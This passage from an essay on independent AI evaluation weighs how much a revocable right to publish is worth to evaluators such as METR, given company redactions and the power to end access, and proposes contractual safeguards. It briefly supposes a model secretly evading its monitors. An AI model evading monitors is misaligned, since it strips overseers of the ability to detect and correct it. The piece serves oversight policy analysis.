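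If that is right, readers should expect the heaviest redactions on the subject Amodei thinks society most needs to be warned about. Cotra recognises that evaluators will have to accept some redactions to protect intellectual property. Her argument doesn't settle who should decide when a redaction goes too far, which at Anthropic is decided by the company itself.

### What is a revocable right to publish worth?

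A week after Anthropic announced its terms, Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. Researchers told NPR they had similar doubts about OpenAI's programme. Both companies created their programmes voluntarily and could presumably end them.

A right to publish still has some value even if the developer can withdraw it. METR can publish a report on what it has already seen, and Anthropic can't block it. If Anthropic then expelled METR, many people would assume that METR had found something serious. Unless a report is very damaging, expelling the evaluator would probably hurt the company more than tolerating the report.

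This protection is weakest for the most serious findings. If METR concluded that Anthropic's next model was secretly evading its monitors and that releasing it would be reckless, a few weeks of bad publicity might hurt Anthropic less than a long delay to its most important product. Anthropic could redact most of the evidence, leaving METR with little to support its conclusion, or end the access METR needed to investigate further.

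METR noted in its November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it published the criticism anyway. An evaluator that has fewer supporters or is unknown to the public might be less willing to take that risk.

Contracts could make evaluators' right to publish more secure without a new law. A developer could agree to give notice before ending access, to let the evaluator finish any assessment under way, and to let it publish a final statement about why the arrangement ended. An outside arbitrator could decide disputed redactions. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly provides for this by letting the evaluator appeal to a board committee, but the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI.
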